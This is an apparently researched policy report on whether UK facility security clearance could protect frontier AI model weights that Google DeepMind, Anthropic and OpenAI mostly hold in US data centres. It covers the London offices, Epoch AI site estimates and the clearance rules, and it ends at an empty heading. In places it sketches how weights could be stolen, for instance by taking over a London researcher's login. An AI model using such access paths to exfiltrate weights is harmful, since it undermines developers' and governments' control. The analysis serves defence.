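# What British site accreditation can protect when frontier AI models are held in US data centres

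## Model weights, London offices and British site accreditation

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, and employ researchers in London. Almost all the large data centres that outsiders can link to them are in the United States. Britain has a long-standing scheme, facility security clearance, under which the government approves particular premises to hold secret material. An official or company security lead worried about model theft might reasonably ask whether to put one of the London offices through this scheme. The answer depends on where the model is held and how much of the route to it runs through London.

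### Weights and copies

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. When a user types a question, software turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights contain most of what the developer paid for. The program that does the multiplying is fairly short, and much of it is public.

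Training sets the weights. They start out random, and the model predicts the next fragment of a text. The training program measures how wrong the prediction was, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η sets the size of the step. Training a frontier model repeats this over trillions of fragments and occupies a cluster (a large group of linked AI chips in one or more data centres) for weeks or months. Later training on human judgements and on tasks with checkable answers changes the weights again.

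An ordinary customer never handles a model's weights. The customer sends a question to the company's servers and gets an answer back, and the company can log the exchange, refuse it or close the account. Someone who holds a copy of the weights needs suitable chips, software that matches the model's design and, if the company encrypted the file, the key. They can then run the model without the company's consent, and the company can't recall the copy. When developers publish their weights, for example, strangers download the files and run them without dealing with the developer.

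Size is a weak barrier to copying a model. The three companies do not publish how many weights their frontier models have, but a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

There is also rarely just one copy of the weights. During training, the cluster saves them at intervals so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work, and each saved version is a working model of a sort. The company keeps the finished weights in storage and loads copies into the memory of the chips that answer users' requests. A busy product needs many such copies, and a company may spread them over several data centres or countries to cut delays or to meet customers' rules about where data goes. Researchers load further copies to test and modify. A thief needs only one complete copy of a good version, and could take it from somewhere other than the building where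 the model was trained.

### What the three companies do in London

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has by far the largest British workforce. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* put it at around 2,000 people in February 2026. This press figure covers the whole country and does not separate researchers from other staff. Google is also moving teams into a new 11-storey building in King's Cross, according to Constantin's *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (2026).

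DeepMind's British company is DeepMind Technologies Limited, which belongs to a British holding company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, and ultimately to Alphabet Inc., Google's American parent. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the company sold research and development to the rest of the group for £1,325 million that year. Other Alphabet companies employ its workforce, including its researchers, as DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* explains. Group companies charged it about £1,012 million for staff and related costs in 2024. An official who wants to know which legal entity employs the staff in an office will have to ask.

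The same accounts show that the company's information technology originally cost £709,000 and was valued at nil by the end of 2024. That sum would barely buy cheap laptops for 2,000 people, let alone a computing cluster, so other parts of Alphabet presumably own the machines the researchers use. The company bought 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating over the year, an average draw of about 0.84 megawatts, which is plausible for offices but far too little for training a frontier model. Weights could still be held in Britain, because another Alphabet company could own servers here that would not appear in these accounts.

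Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more than 200 employees in London in April 2026, when it announced a new office for up to 800. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* placed the new office in the Knowledge Quarter, around King's Cross. About 60 of the 200 were AI safety researchers, according to a LinkedIn post by Pip White, one of Anthropic's regional heads, reported in TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion*. The post said the London operation also included commercial work, so the headcount is a poor guide to how many people handle models.

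Anthropic's *Employee Candidate Privacy Notice* (2025) lists a British company, Anthropic Limited, in the same group as Anthropic, PBC and two other European companies. Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)* gives its date of incorporation as 19 January 2023 and its business as software development, but does not show who owns its shares. Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, presumably owns them, either directly or through another member of the group. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a stock market listing, an entity that the co-founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

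The size of OpenAI's London workforce depends heavily on who is counted. The company had around 30 researchers there in February 2026, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Less than two months later, Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026) gave a total of about 200 staff, including engineering, customer support, policy, marketing and sales as well as research. The accounts of OpenAI's London-based subsidiary show a monthly average of 110 employees during 2025, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). Rapid hiring probably explains most of the gap between 110 and 200.

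The 30 matter more than their number suggests. OpenAI said that its London team was contributing to Codex, its coding assistant, and to GPT-5.2, then a recent model. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that staff there would "own key components" of the company's frontier research, City AM reported. That work probably requires some ability to run or modify models that OpenAI has not released, but these statements do not show how much ability the staff have or what controls apply to it.

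OpenAI has leased 88,500 square feet at Regent Quarter in King's Cross, with room for 544 people. The office is expected to open in 2027 (RTÉ, *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*). Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised on the lease, lists research and engineering among the teams that will move in. OpenAI announced the lease in April 2026, days after pausing its main British data centre project.

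Like DeepMind Technologies, OpenAI's subsidiary carries out research and charges the work to its parent. Ingham reports research and development costs of £117.8 million for 2025. The parent presumably owns the results because it pays for the research, although the reported figures do not confirm this. If it does, a British official dealing with the London company would be dealing with people who work on the weights, but the authority to move or lock down the weights would be in America.

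### What facility security clearance approves

Facility security clearance (FSC) is British approval for a named site to hold material classified SECRET or above, or foreign partners' material classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. People in the defence industry still use its old name, List X. The Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, a guidance page last updated in April 2026, describes it as a formal assessment that a contractor can hold, process or manufacture such material on its own premises. The approval covers only the site, not the whole company, and the scheme does not clear AI models. A company cannot apply for FSC itself. A contracting authority, meaning a government department or other permitted body, must sponsor the site, normally because a contract will bring classified work there. Whether an AI company's office could meet this and the other conditions is a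 separate question.

Each clearance applies to a specific facility, and a larger supplier may need several, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2023). All three companies are moving people into new London premises. If OpenAI's present rooms had clearance, it would not cover Regent Quarter when that site opens in 2027.

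Site clearance is separate from the vetting of individuals, though people often confuse the two. National security vetting assesses whether a person is fit to see classified material, whatever building they work in, so an uncleared site can have vetted people in it. Another accreditation, Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), covers how a supplier vets and oversees its cleared staff. The Ministry of Defence requires defence suppliers without IPSA to go through it alongside FSC, so suppliers tend to get the two together.

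The line between clearing a site and certifying an IT system is a little less clear. The Ministry of Defence sends firms with questions about accredited systems to a different team, and Dstl, the ministry's science and technology laboratory, lists physical security and cyber security as separate requirements for its suppliers. But accrediting a supplier includes assessing its cyber controls as well as its physical and personnel ones, and a cleared supplier must put a named employee in charge of cyber security. Clearance would therefore probably improve how an office runs its computers, but those controls are meant to protect the classified material that the supplier holds. Nothing in the policy's description of FSC makes a data centre abroad part of the cleared site just because someone at the site can log in to it.

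### Whether any of the offices already has clearance

None of the accounts, filings, lease announcements or press reports described above shows that a London office of Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI holds clearance, or that a contracting authority has sponsored one for it. This is only weak evidence that the offices are not cleared, because the Ministry of Defence treats the knowledge that a supplier holds FSC as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a marking for government information that needs extra care. A supplier may tell only government personnel and other cleared suppliers, since a public announcement would reveal that the site has something worth stealing.

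A cleared office that follows this rule does not mention clearance on its website or in its annual accounts, and neither does an office that has never considered clearance. The lack of a public record is therefore very weak evidence of whether an office is cleared.

Looking for signs that a company has sought clearance is unlikely to help much either. Suppliers cannot request it themselves, so the only traces may be a sponsor's discussions and a tender, both of which may be confidential. An official can ask the ministry's Industry Security Assurance Centre, which confirms whether a supplier holds FSC. A security lead at one of the companies can ask the board member responsible for security, a role every cleared supplier must fill. Anyone else should treat the status of all three offices as unknown.

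### A researcher in King's Cross

Suppose a researcher in King's Cross is trying to make a model better at writing code, and the weights are held in an American data centre. She passes the front desk, opens a company laptop and logs in. The laptop connects over the company's network to the cluster, where her permissions let her start a job. The job loads a copy of the weights onto chips in the data centre, trains it a little further and saves the new version there. The weights stay in America throughout, and only graphs, sample answers and error messages come back to London.

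The companies' real arrangements may differ from this illustration and from one another, but it shows why accrediting the building is poorly suited to protecting the weights. A burglar who got past the guards that night would find no weights to steal, though he might find notes on unpublished training methods that would help a rival build a similar model. A more patient intruder would take over the researcher's login without entering the building, or persuade her to misuse it, and then try to have the American machines send out a copy of the weights. Physical security in London would not prevent this if her login also works from home.

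There are four things in this picture that somebody could secure:

- the London office and the people who work in it;
- the access path, which is the chain of person, device, login, network and permission that leads from the researcher to the weights;
- the American cluster, where the weights are and where the company can refuse to let them out;
- any copies of the weights in Britain, such as serving copies for British customers.

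British site accreditation applies most directly to the London office. It could also apply to copies of the model weights held in Britain, if they were on qualifying premises. It applies only partly to the access path, and it does not obviously apply to the American cluster at all.

Assessors can weigh the four in the order listed, but they must first establish where the copies of the weights are, whether a London office could qualify for clearance at all, and what paths lead out of it. The location of the copies comes first, because a single complete set of weights on a London server would change the value of everything else.

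## Establishing where the models are trained and stored

No public register lists the buildings that hold a frontier model's weights. Outsiders can still find many of the buildings where the companies run their chips, because a large AI data centre covers a lot of land, needs permits from local authorities and produces so much heat that its cooling equipment is visible in satellite photographs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, maintains a detailed public database of such sites. It began with 13 American data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and had grown to 99 sites worldwide by December 2026.

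An assessor can use this database as a first draft of an inventory. Some columns are much more reliable than others, so it helps to know how Epoch fills them in.

### How Epoch finds and measures a site

The search starts with a lead, such as a company announcement or a news story. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch's staff had read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Warehouses and factories can look much like data centres from above, but they rarely combine large banks of cooling units with rows of backup generators and a substation next door.

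Permit applications contain some details that photographs don't show. An American data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Companies also disclose a good deal in annual reports, earnings calls and social media posts.

Epoch then estimates the site's IT power, which is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

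IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for the heat from lighting and power supplies. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying at the time.

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch converts the total into H100 equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, which can do 1,979 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers. A site rated at 100,000 H100e might contain 40,000 newer chips.

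The computing capacity of the site OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, for example, can be estimated from its power. The developer, Crusoe, reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power for each Nvidia GB200 chip at about 2,090 watts and its speed at 2.53 H100e. Dividing 103 megawatts by 2,090 watts gives roughly 49,000 chips, or 125,000 H100e, per building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a close figure of 127,000 per building, and a published total of 1,019,000 for eight buildings.

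The evidence behind the Abilene entry also varies in strength. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch counts them as running from 1 November because one of them looked about as finished in March as an earlier building had looked seven months before it opened. A quarter of Abilene's stated capacity is therefore extrapolated from photographs, though the estimate is probably decent.

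Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. It once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling to measure, so the estimate for the large Amazon site in Epoch's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on other evidence, such as a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running there in October 2025.

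Revisions can be larger than these margins suggest. In mid-2026 Epoch put Google's Council Bluffs site in Iowa at 92,000 H100e for June 2025. By August, Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* gave 179,000 for the same date. Epoch must therefore have changed its assumptions, probably about the chips in the buildings. This matters less for locating model weights, because the address can be exactly right even when the capacity estimate is out by a factor of two.

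### The main sites, company by company

The address is usually the most certain part of an entry, and the user's name is often the least certain. Epoch AI grades its confidence on each site's page. It names Anthropic as a user without qualification at New Carlisle and in *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*, its pages for two sites in Memphis. It lists OpenAI as only a "likely" user in *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Its lowest grade, "speculative", applies to OpenAI in *CoreWeave Norway*, and to Google DeepMind at Council Bluffs and in *Google Pryor (North)*, *Google Columbus* and *Google New Albany*.

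The table gives Epoch's latest estimates, which date from between June and December 2026.

| AI company | Site | State or country | Owner of the chips | Capacity (H100e) | Epoch's confidence in the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | Unqualified |
| Anthropic | Colossus 1 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 276,000 | Unqualified |
| Anthropic, with Cursor and SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | Unqualified |
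| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | Unqualified |
| OpenAI, with Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | Likely |
| OpenAI, with Microsoft | Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Microsoft | 446,000 | Likely |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave Norway | Norway | CoreWeave | 51,000 | Speculative |
| OpenAI | Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42 (likely) | Under construction; 2,021,000 projected for early 2028 | Unqualified |
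| Google DeepMind | Pryor (North) | Oklahoma | Google | 637,000 | Speculative |
| Google DeepMind | Council Bluffs (East) | Iowa | Google | 339,000 | Speculative |
| Google DeepMind | Columbus | Ohio | Google | 332,000 | Speculative |
| Google DeepMind | New Albany | Ohio | Google | 324,000 | Speculative |

A mid-2026 Epoch AI study of how fast the largest data centres were growing came with a table of 56 named sites. The table attributed 17 to Google DeepMind, 12 to OpenAI and six to Anthropic. All of these were in the United States except one OpenAI site in the United Arab Emirates, and none of the 56 sites was in Britain.

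Later data change this picture slightly. The Norwegian site is already running, so OpenAI may now have a small foreign cluster in operation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* reports that the Emirati site was still under construction in mid-November 2026. The mid-2026 table drops the confidence grades, so anyone who copied the Pryor entry from it would present a guess about DeepMind as fact.

The lack of a British site is fairly good evidence that none of the three companies had a very large cluster in Britain in mid-2026. Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, and a British cluster the size of Abilene would have attracted plenty of press. However, the lack of a site is poor evidence about small clusters.

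Any such list also goes out of date quickly. SpaceXAI's predecessor ran its own models at Colossus 1 until Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all of the site's capacity. At Narvik in Norway, Microsoft took capacity that the owner had originally intended for OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, a week after OpenAI paused its British project. An assessor should date every entry and expect to redo the list within months.

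### What the sites cannot tell an assessor

Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. A rough check for individual companies also leaves a large gap. Epoch puts OpenAI's total at about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The sites linked to OpenAI in Epoch's mid-2026 table had about one million H100e in operation at that date, even counting all the capacity at sites OpenAI probably shared with Microsoft. On these figures, about 40% of OpenAI's computing capacity was outside those sites.

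Anthropic's position was similar. Epoch estimates that the company had more than a million H100e at the end of 2025, with two Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi supplying 500,000 to 700,000 of them. Anthropic rented much of the rest from Amazon and Google at sites Epoch has not identified. All these estimates have wide margins of error, so the size of the gaps is uncertain, but they are unlikely to be zero.

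A site far too small for Epoch to notice can hold a complete model. A single rack of 72 GB200 chips has enough memory for several copies of a two-terabyte model and, by Epoch's figures, would draw about 150 kilowatts. The Norwegian cluster, the smallest operating site in the table above, has about 280 times that power. Such a rack could sit in an ordinary commercial data centre in Slough, and satellite photographs would not reveal it.

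#### Training and serving

Knowing that a company uses a data centre does not show whether it trains models there, experiments on them or uses them to answer customers' requests. Epoch counts data centres used for any of these purposes, but press reports sometimes specify which. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used to train Grok* reported that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 for inference, which means running finished models rather than training them. If so, the copies of models at Colossus 1 are used to answer customers' requests.

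A model may have been trained at more than one site. Microsoft has linked its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites so that they can work on one training job, and it says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that training now takes the infrastructure of several data centres. Google may work in a similar way. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the largest campuses, treats Google's neighbouring campuses around Columbus as one cluster and those around Omaha, including Council Bluffs, as another. Epoch lists Columbus and New Albany separately, so two careful counts can give different numbers of places to protect.

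When several sites share a training job, where the weights are held depends on how the engineers divide the work. They can give each site a full copy of the model and a different portion of the text. The sites then exchange their proposed adjustments so that all the copies change together, and every site holds a complete set of weights. Alternatively, the engineers can put some layers of the model at one site and the rest at another. To steal the whole model, a thief would then need access to both sites or to the saved checkpoints. Later stages, such as further training on tasks with checkable answers, may run at a different site.

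For a particular model, the developer's technical report or system card (the document that describes a model and its safety tests) is a better source than Epoch, which tracks buildings. An assessor should look for the type of chip, the cloud provider and the number of sites. The type of chip alone can narrow the search. Trainium2 chips, for example, would point towards Amazon and probably towards New Carlisle. If a report mentions several unnamed data centres, the assessor would know not to treat the largest known site as the only one. If the documents don't give a location, the assessor should write "unknown" in the inventory rather than infer one from the table above.

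#### Files and backups

The largest gap in the public evidence is where weights are stored. Epoch's method detects AI chips through the power and cooling they need, but weight files can be stored on ordinary servers, which Epoch does not look for. The saved checkpoints from a training run might be in the same building as the cluster, across the road or in another country. Backups are especially likely to be elsewhere, because a fire could destroy both the original and a backup kept in the same building. The table therefore shows places where weights are very likely to be loaded at some point, but not how many other places store them.

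#### The location of the people in charge

Where a model's managers work does not show where the model is stored. Suppose that Google moved the leadership of Gemini's development from London to California. Leaders in California would then approve training runs, grant access and decide on releases, which would make them more attractive targets for spies. The model files would stay in Oklahoma, Iowa or wherever else Google keeps them. London would not necessarily become much safer, since researchers there would keep their access until somebody withdrew it. An assessor who hears of such a move should update the list of people with access, but has no reason to change the list of places where the model is held.

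### Who controls the buildings

Even a complete list of sites would not show who can improve security there. Epoch AI finds that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. SoftBank owns the hardware at two of the seven American sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and Oracle owns it at the other five, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Google DeepMind, by contrast, gets its capacity from its parent, so Google can settle most security questions within the group.

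A company called QTS built Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI is probably one of the users. If OpenAI wanted stricter searches at the door, it would presumably have to ask Microsoft, and Microsoft might have to ask QTS. Whether either has to agree depends on contracts that are mostly private. OpenAI's London office could therefore make reliable promises about physical security at the site only as far as those contracts allow.

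Some companies that rent computing capacity to AI developers also compete with them. SpaceXAI develops the Grok models and owns the chips at both Colossus sites, which Anthropic uses. Google also competes with Anthropic and rents computing capacity to it. Encryption and restrictions on administrators may prevent either company from reading Anthropic's weights. But an assessor who lists only "Anthropic" beside such a site omits the company whose staff have physical access to the machines.

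Cloud partners also hold copies because they offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. Epoch estimates that such hosting accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models may have used up to about a quarter as much capacity as OpenAI's own fleet. The developer may not have operational control over the chips used for this hosting. Serving copies could therefore be in any country where a partner offers the model, including Britain, and the partner may know better than the developer which buildings hold them.

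### The inventory to request

Public evidence can get an assessor as far as a list of probable sites with gaps in it. Only the company, with help from its partners, can supply the rest. The assessor should ask for one line for each stored copy of the weights, with these details:

- **The model and version.** This includes unreleased models and intermediate checkpoints. It also includes versions that staff have modified for particular customers or compressed to run more cheaply, because a compressed version may be nearly as capable as the original.
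- **What the copy is for.** The usual answers are training, research, serving and backup. Copies that the company has lent to outside testers belong here too.
- **The building.** The name of a cloud region is not enough, since one region can contain several buildings with different owners.
- **The owners and operators.** The company should name whoever owns the building, whoever owns the chips or disks, and whoever employs the people who maintain them, and should say which contract sets the security rules.
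- **The jurisdiction.** This means the country where the building stands and also the home country of each firm that controls the copy. An American cloud company's data centre in Britain may have to answer to both governments.
- **Encryption and keys.** An encrypted backup is much less useful to a thief if the key is somewhere else, so the company should say who holds the key and where.
- **Dates.** The company should record when it made the copy, when it plans to delete it and how it will confirm the deletion.

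Old checkpoints are probably the easiest copies to miss. A training run can leave dozens of them, and a late one may be almost as capable as the finished model.

The assessor can use the public data again to check the companies' answers. If Anthropic's list left out New Carlisle, or OpenAI's left out Abilene, the assessor should ask why, though there may be an innocent reason, such as a recent change of use. The assessor can also check storage bills and records of large transfers between sites, because someone may have copied a model for an experiment and forgotten about a copy that the storage provider is still charging for.

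A finished inventory would also show a thief where to find every copy, so a company may reasonably refuse to share all of it with an outsider. In that case, a British official could ask only for the number of complete copies in each country, the owner of each building that holds one, and whether any copy is in the United Kingdom.

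## Testing whether a London office qualifies for clearance

A London office of Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI could probably get facility security clearance if a government customer wanted secret work done there. American ownership does not rule it out, and a rich company can meet most of the other conditions by appointing the right people and rebuilding a floor of the office. It is much less clear that the clearance would protect what the company is most worried about losing.

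The rules are in version 1.4 of the Ministry of Defence's clearance policy, dated March 2024, which still seems to be current. The ministry's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), a running list of notices last updated on 2 December 2026, includes the 2023 notice about the policy and nothing that replaces it. Cleared suppliers also get notices through a restricted website, so an assessor should confirm this with the Industry Security Assurance Centre, which runs the scheme for defence contracts. Other departments accredit their own suppliers and may do so slightly differently.

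### A sponsor and a reason

A company cannot apply for clearance itself, so it needs a sponsor. The sponsor can be the Ministry of Defence, another government department, NATO, or a foreign government that has a security agreement with Britain. The American government could therefore sponsor an office in King's Cross if it wanted American secrets handled there.

A company that already has clearance can also sponsor a subcontractor for classified work if the government customer agrees. This is a plausible route for an AI company, because a defence manufacturer might win a contract and need a model for it. The application form in the Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026) covers the subcontractor's parent company, anyone who holds more than a fifth of its shares or loan capital, and every director's present and past nationalities. The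 subcontractor's site needs full clearance before any SECRET material arrives.

Friendly relations with the government are not enough to qualify an office for clearance. In December 2025, Google DeepMind and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed to cooperate in areas including AI security. But DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is voluntary, creates no financial commitments and does not mention accrediting any site. Google LLC of California signed it, rather than a British company.

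The supplier must also have a legitimate reason to keep material classified above OFFICIAL on its own premises. According to the Ministry of Defence, this means a contract at SECRET or above (or a foreign one at CONFIDENTIAL or above), with either the work done or the material held at the supplier's site. An AI company could do a good deal of classified work without clearance for its office if its engineers did all the secret work inside a government building, though they would still need vetting.

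A company can bid for a contract without clearance. The ministry can choose an uncleared bidder and then assess its site, but it cannot award the contract until the site passes. If bidders must hold secret material while preparing their tenders, the ministry can grant a provisional clearance first.

### Company, board and foreign owner

The supplier must be registered at Companies House. All three AI companies have British subsidiaries, so they can easily meet this requirement, but the department should make sure that the British subsidiary signs the contract.

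At least half of the supplier's board must be British nationals who legally live in the UK. A British director who lives in San Francisco would not count, nor would a French director who lives in London. Dual nationals count, subject to any restrictions. If exactly half the directors qualify, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The Ministry of Defence may ask for a British majority if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure or if the site will hold a lot of classified material.

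The ministry accepts a "UK Management Board" in place of the board of directors, so an American parent would not have to change its own board. Companies House publishes directors' nationalities and countries of residence, so an assessor can check each subsidiary's statutory board in a few minutes, but a management board may not be listed there.

The ministry then looks at foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A supplier is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that may be contrary to British national security. The power can be indirect, and it counts even if nobody has used it. An American parent that owns all the shares in its British subsidiary can normally replace the directors, so it clearly has power over the company. Whether it could use that power against British interests is a matter of judgement. The ministry considers:

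- any evidence of economic or government espionage against the UK;
- any record of enforcement action or unauthorised technology transfer;
- the type and sensitivity of the material that the site will hold;
- the nature and extent of the foreign influence;
- how much of the company a foreign government or other party owns or controls.

An American AI company would probably do well on most of these. The ministry expects to deal with foreign-owned suppliers, and its main safeguards are the half-British board and security clauses in the contract. An investor from a less friendly country could make clearance harder to get.

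The supplier has to report changes immediately, and in advance where possible, including new directors and any foreign purchase that takes a holding to 5% or more of the company's stock. Anthropic has filed to list its shares, and a listing would make such holdings easier to acquire. The policy is unclear about whether a 5% stake in an American parent counts as a stake in its British subsidiary, so a company in this position should ask before it lists.

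### Officers, inspection and renewal

Three security posts must go to British nationals, who may hold another nationality too, and who pass national security vetting. These are the board member responsible for security, the facility security controller, who runs day-to-day security at the site, and the personnel security controller, who decides which colleagues to put forward for vetting. One person can hold both controller posts. The ministry sets no nationality rule for the cyber security officer, although that officer is probably the most directly involved of the four in protecting model weights.

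The inspection starts with a form, after which the Industry Security Assurance Centre asks other organisations about the company's competence and reliability. It also sends an adviser to review the site's physical security, management and procedures and tell the company what to improve. Once the company has made the improvements, the centre confirms the clearance in writing and informs the local police. If the centre refuses clearance, it may be unable to explain why. After the company signs the contract, the adviser returns to assess the risks in more detail and may ask for further changes, such as new barriers or alarms. The ministry doesn't charge for clearance, but the company pays for the building work.

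Visits then recur every two years if the site holds material up to SECRET and every year if it holds TOP SECRET material. The ministry also repeats its checks whenever the ownership or executive board changes. Two years is a long gap for an office growing as fast as OpenAI's, so a lot depends on the company reporting changes to its premises and computer systems between visits, as the rules require.

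When the contract ends and no classified material needs to stay at the site, the sponsor makes sure the company returns or destroys the material, and tells the centre the classified work is over. The policy does not explicitly say that the clearance then lapses, but the company no longer has a reason to hold it. A security lead should not plan on keeping a clearance after the last secret contract ends.

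### Whose secrets the scheme protects

Even if an office passes every test, the scheme covers only certain material. Government departments own the classified assets they give to a supplier and any the supplier generates under the contract. The sponsor lists the classified parts of the work in a security aspects letter. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026), the supplier's security obligations become legally binding only when the sponsor has notified the supplier of them in writing.

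The ordinary weights of Claude, Gemini or GPT would normally fall outside the site's clearance, because each company trained its models at its own expense for its own customers, and the weights are not part of any department's secret contract. They may be worth more to a foreign state than anything on the cleared site, but commercial value does not make them classified.

Some weights could come within the scheme. The ministry gives the example of a radio transmitter that is unclassified except for its operating frequency, which is SECRET. During manufacture, the supplier needs to protect only the components that would reveal the frequency. Similarly, if a department supplied secret recordings and the company trained a copy of its model further on them, somebody who studied the new weights might learn something about the recordings. The letter could therefore classify that copy as SECRET and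 leave the original as an ordinary commercial product.

The FOCI rules fit commercial weights particularly badly. They exist to stop a foreign owner from getting British secrets through its subsidiary, but the weights are the foreign owner's own secrets, and it needs access to them. A half-British board in London would not stop someone from stealing the weights from the parent's systems.

The Ministry of Defence notes in the policy that its baseline controls can also protect a supplier's own assets, technology and expertise. This is only a suggestion, because in the policy's glossary "shall" marks a requirement and "can" marks a capability or a possibility.

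The suggestion is sensible because an alarm will go off whether a burglar wants the ministry's papers or a researcher's notes on algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods, code and results). Staff with security training may also notice odd behaviour anywhere in the company. However, the policy does not require inspectors to check whether someone with a laptop upstairs could copy a model out of a data centre in Indiana.

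### One cleared floor in King's Cross

Suppose the British subsidiary of an American AI company rents five floors of a building in King's Cross. It wins a SECRET contract to help the Royal Navy pick out submarines in sonar recordings, and it sets aside the third floor for the work. Two of its four directors, including the chair, are British and live in Britain. The adviser asks for stronger doors and a separate computer network. The subsidiary installs them, and the ministry clears the floor.

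| Item | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The third floor | Yes | The ministry has inspected and approved it |
| The sonar recordings, and any results that the letter classifies | Yes | The government owns them |
| A model trained further on the recordings | Only if the letter classifies it | The weights may reveal something about the recordings |
| The staff named for the contract | Yes, for that work | They have the right vetting and a need to see the material |
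| The other four floors | No | They hold no classified material |
| The parent company's network and code | No | They are not part of the cleared site |
| The weights in American data centres | No | They are commercial property, held elsewhere |

Most of the company's researchers still work on the other floors, with the same laptops and permissions as before. The third floor may well be the hardest place in the building to reach the weights from, because the ministry is unlikely to let a network that carries SECRET recordings connect to a commercial cluster in Texas.

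An engineer might spend the morning on the third floor, then open her ordinary laptop on the fifth. Her vetting still provides some assurance, but nobody has assessed the laptop's connection to the cluster or decided how much data she should be able to take out of the cluster.

The contract could even make the rest of the building slightly less safe. If a foreign intelligence service found out about the clearance, the other four floors would attract more attention but have no extra protection.

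### Advice without a classified contract

A company without a secret contract can still get security advice from two government bodies. The National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5, advises on physical security and the risks posed by an organisation's own staff. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, covers computer systems. A security lead can ask either body about the whole company, including floors and logins that a clearance inspector would have no reason to examine. The advice is not an accreditation, and the company does not have to follow it.

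Other government work deals more directly with weights. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced a joint research programme by DSIT, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC on protecting model weights and other sensitive assets. Its possible topics include controls that make weights harder to copy, ways to prove that a machine is running only approved software, and monitoring of the fast links between AI chips. All of these could be useful in American data centres as well as British ones. The programme, which does not accredit anybody, asked companies for information in January and February 2026 and planned technical pilots.

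Companies can also use guidance written for the whole industry, which doesn't require a sponsor. In 2024 DSIT consulted on a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which it intended as the basis for a global standard. In October 2026 AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier AI companies most urgently need and said it would develop them with industry. Customers and officials must rely on a company's word that it has used this guidance.

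### What the National Security Act adds

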